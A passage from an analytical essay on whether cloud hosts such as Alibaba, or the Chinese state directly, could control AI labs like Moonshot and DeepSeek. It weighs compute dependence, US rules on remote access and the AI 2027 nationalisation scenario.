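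Until recently Moonshot had an alternative to Alibaba. It prioritises overseas providers for training, according to the person who spoke to Reuters. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba both rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Alibaba's reported 20,000 chips may therefore have supplied a smaller share of Moonshot's training compute than their number suggests.

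The US rule will make Moonshot more dependent on Alibaba in 2027 by cutting off its foreign hosts. Suppose Alibaba supplies 40% of Moonshot's research computing and foreign hosts supply the rest. If Alibaba withdraws for six months, Moonshot loses about 1.4 months of its lead, at *a* = 0.5. Once the foreign hosts are gone, Alibaba supplies nearly everything, and its withdrawal would stop Moonshot's research almost completely. Alibaba will also lose overseas machines under the rule, so it will want to use more of its chips in China for Qwen, and it could turn Moonshot away simply to free up capacity.

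To avoid this, Moonshot is looking for computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips. If it succeeds, Alibaba's share of its computing will fall again.

By threatening to withdraw its chips, Alibaba could perhaps get Moonshot to delay a release or give Alibaba early access to a model. It would have trouble getting months of willing work from Moonshot's researchers, because they could leave for DeepSeek or Tencent.

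Kimi overtook Qwen in 2026 while running on Alibaba's machines, which counts a little against the view that Alibaba commands Moonshot. The evidence would be stronger if Moonshot overtook Qwen again after February 2027, when it may have no alternative to Alibaba, and Alibaba still rented it more chips. It would also be stronger if Moonshot made a decision that clearly cost Alibaba money, such as licensing its next model to Tencent's cloud but not to Alibaba's, and then had no trouble over the machines it rents from Alibaba.

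### Would the state use the host?

The best-documented case of a government slowing down a lab through its hosts is the American rule on remote access, which may double the time between Moonshot's releases. Washington acts through the hosts because it can't give Moonshot orders. Beijing can summon Moonshot's founder, so it has much less need to go through the hosts.

Beijing's main reason to go through a lab's cloud host, rather than to the lab itself, would be secrecy. Officials might not know about a model that a lab keeps for its own researchers, but they could ask the host about large training runs without the lab finding out. A host is most useful to the state when the lab is hiding a lead, because officials could download anything the lab published.

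On this argument, the state could use the host to learn what a lab is doing, and could cut off the lab's computing power with one order to the host. It could hardly direct the lab through the host without the lab finding out, so it would have little reason to do that instead of talking to the founder.

DeepSeek is a partial test because it has trained on its own group's machines. If officials worked mainly through hosts, they should find DeepSeek harder to reach. So far, they seem to have treated it like the other labs. Its staff need approval to travel, as Alibaba's do, and the internet regulator checked both DeepSeek and Moonshot over their reported use of Claude. This is evidence against hosts being important to the state, though these measures concern people and data rather than a secret model.

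The view would gain support if officials pressed DeepSeek or Zhipu to move from their own data centres to a cloud company's. It would lose support if the government required labs to report large training runs themselves, or if the industry ministry could already see what each customer uses through its monitoring of computing power.

### "AI 2027" and the state-run lab

The best-known scenario in which the Chinese state takes over directly is *AI 2027*, by the forecasters and writers Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It describes month by month how AI might become superhuman. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its best lab, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the leading American one. China's leader, who has been reluctant to join an AI race, now commits to it.

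The government begins to nationalise AI research by requiring labs to share what they learn. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent, and the state builds them a giant data centre next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI computing and gets more than 80% of the new chips. Chinese spies later steal the weights of the American lab's best model.

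The formula shows why a government might do this. If a lab's share of the country's computing rose from 10% to 50%, it would work about 2.2 times as fast at *a* = 0.5. Several labs would have to stop, but the country would gain if only the fastest lab counts. The chips would have to come from their owners, which in reality include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In this scenario the state takes the hosts' machines and deals with the researchers itself, so the hosts don't command anyone.

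A common objection to this picture of China is that Beijing wants AI in factories and offices more than it wants superintelligence. MERICS, a German research institute on China, contrasts China's focus on spreading AI through the economy with the American quest for superintelligence, though it doesn't discuss this scenario. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that panellists at the World Economic Forum broadly agreed that China doesn't treat AI as a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

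The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. It describes AGI as a top priority in the party's increasingly centralised technology planning, and says success would also tie the resulting models to the party's rule. Qian warns that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements. The same caution applies here, because a priority in a plan doesn't mean that officials are ready to merge the labs.

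The evidence about factories and offices doesn't refute the scenario, though. In *AI 2027*, the leader also starts with other priorities, and changes his mind when he sees how fast the American lab is moving. The plans of 2025 don't show whether something similar would change minds in Beijing.

The scenario's dates have been less accurate. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a merger. The labs were competing with each other and selling shares to the public, and state investors had accepted non-voting shares in DeepSeek. Kokotajlo and colleagues described one possible path, so a missed date is only weak evidence against the general idea. But it does undermine the assumption that a gap of about six months is enough to make Beijing act, because the real gap has been about that size.

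Merging labs could also slow them down. Researchers who had been rivals would have to agree on one design, and the best of them might stop working or try to leave. The American scenario-writers may also have missed how the idea looks from China, but the early Chinese reaction is little help in judging this. In the first days after AI 2027 was published, many Chinese-language reports left out DeepCent and the race with the United States and kept to the technical parts, according to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*.

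ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes less drastic ways for the state to deal with a lab directly. The title refers to Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. When a Chinese lab builds a similar model, ChinaTalk expects one of three outcomes. The government might hardly interfere. It might give access to ministries first, then to trusted companies, and only later and in a limited form to consumers. Or the model might stay inside labs and ministries, with the public hearing only rumours about it. In all three cases, the cloud company would only need to keep the machines running.

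M4, which MiniMax put on sale with some of its hacking abilities reduced, is a first, weak test. Nobody has reported that ministries got it first or that officials set the conditions of sale. The government seems to have hardly interfered, which counts slightly against the view that the state would go straight to a leading lab. But M4 is well behind the best American models, and officials may not have thought it worth the trouble. A Chinese model that was clearly ahead of every rival and went on public sale without delay would be much stronger evidence.
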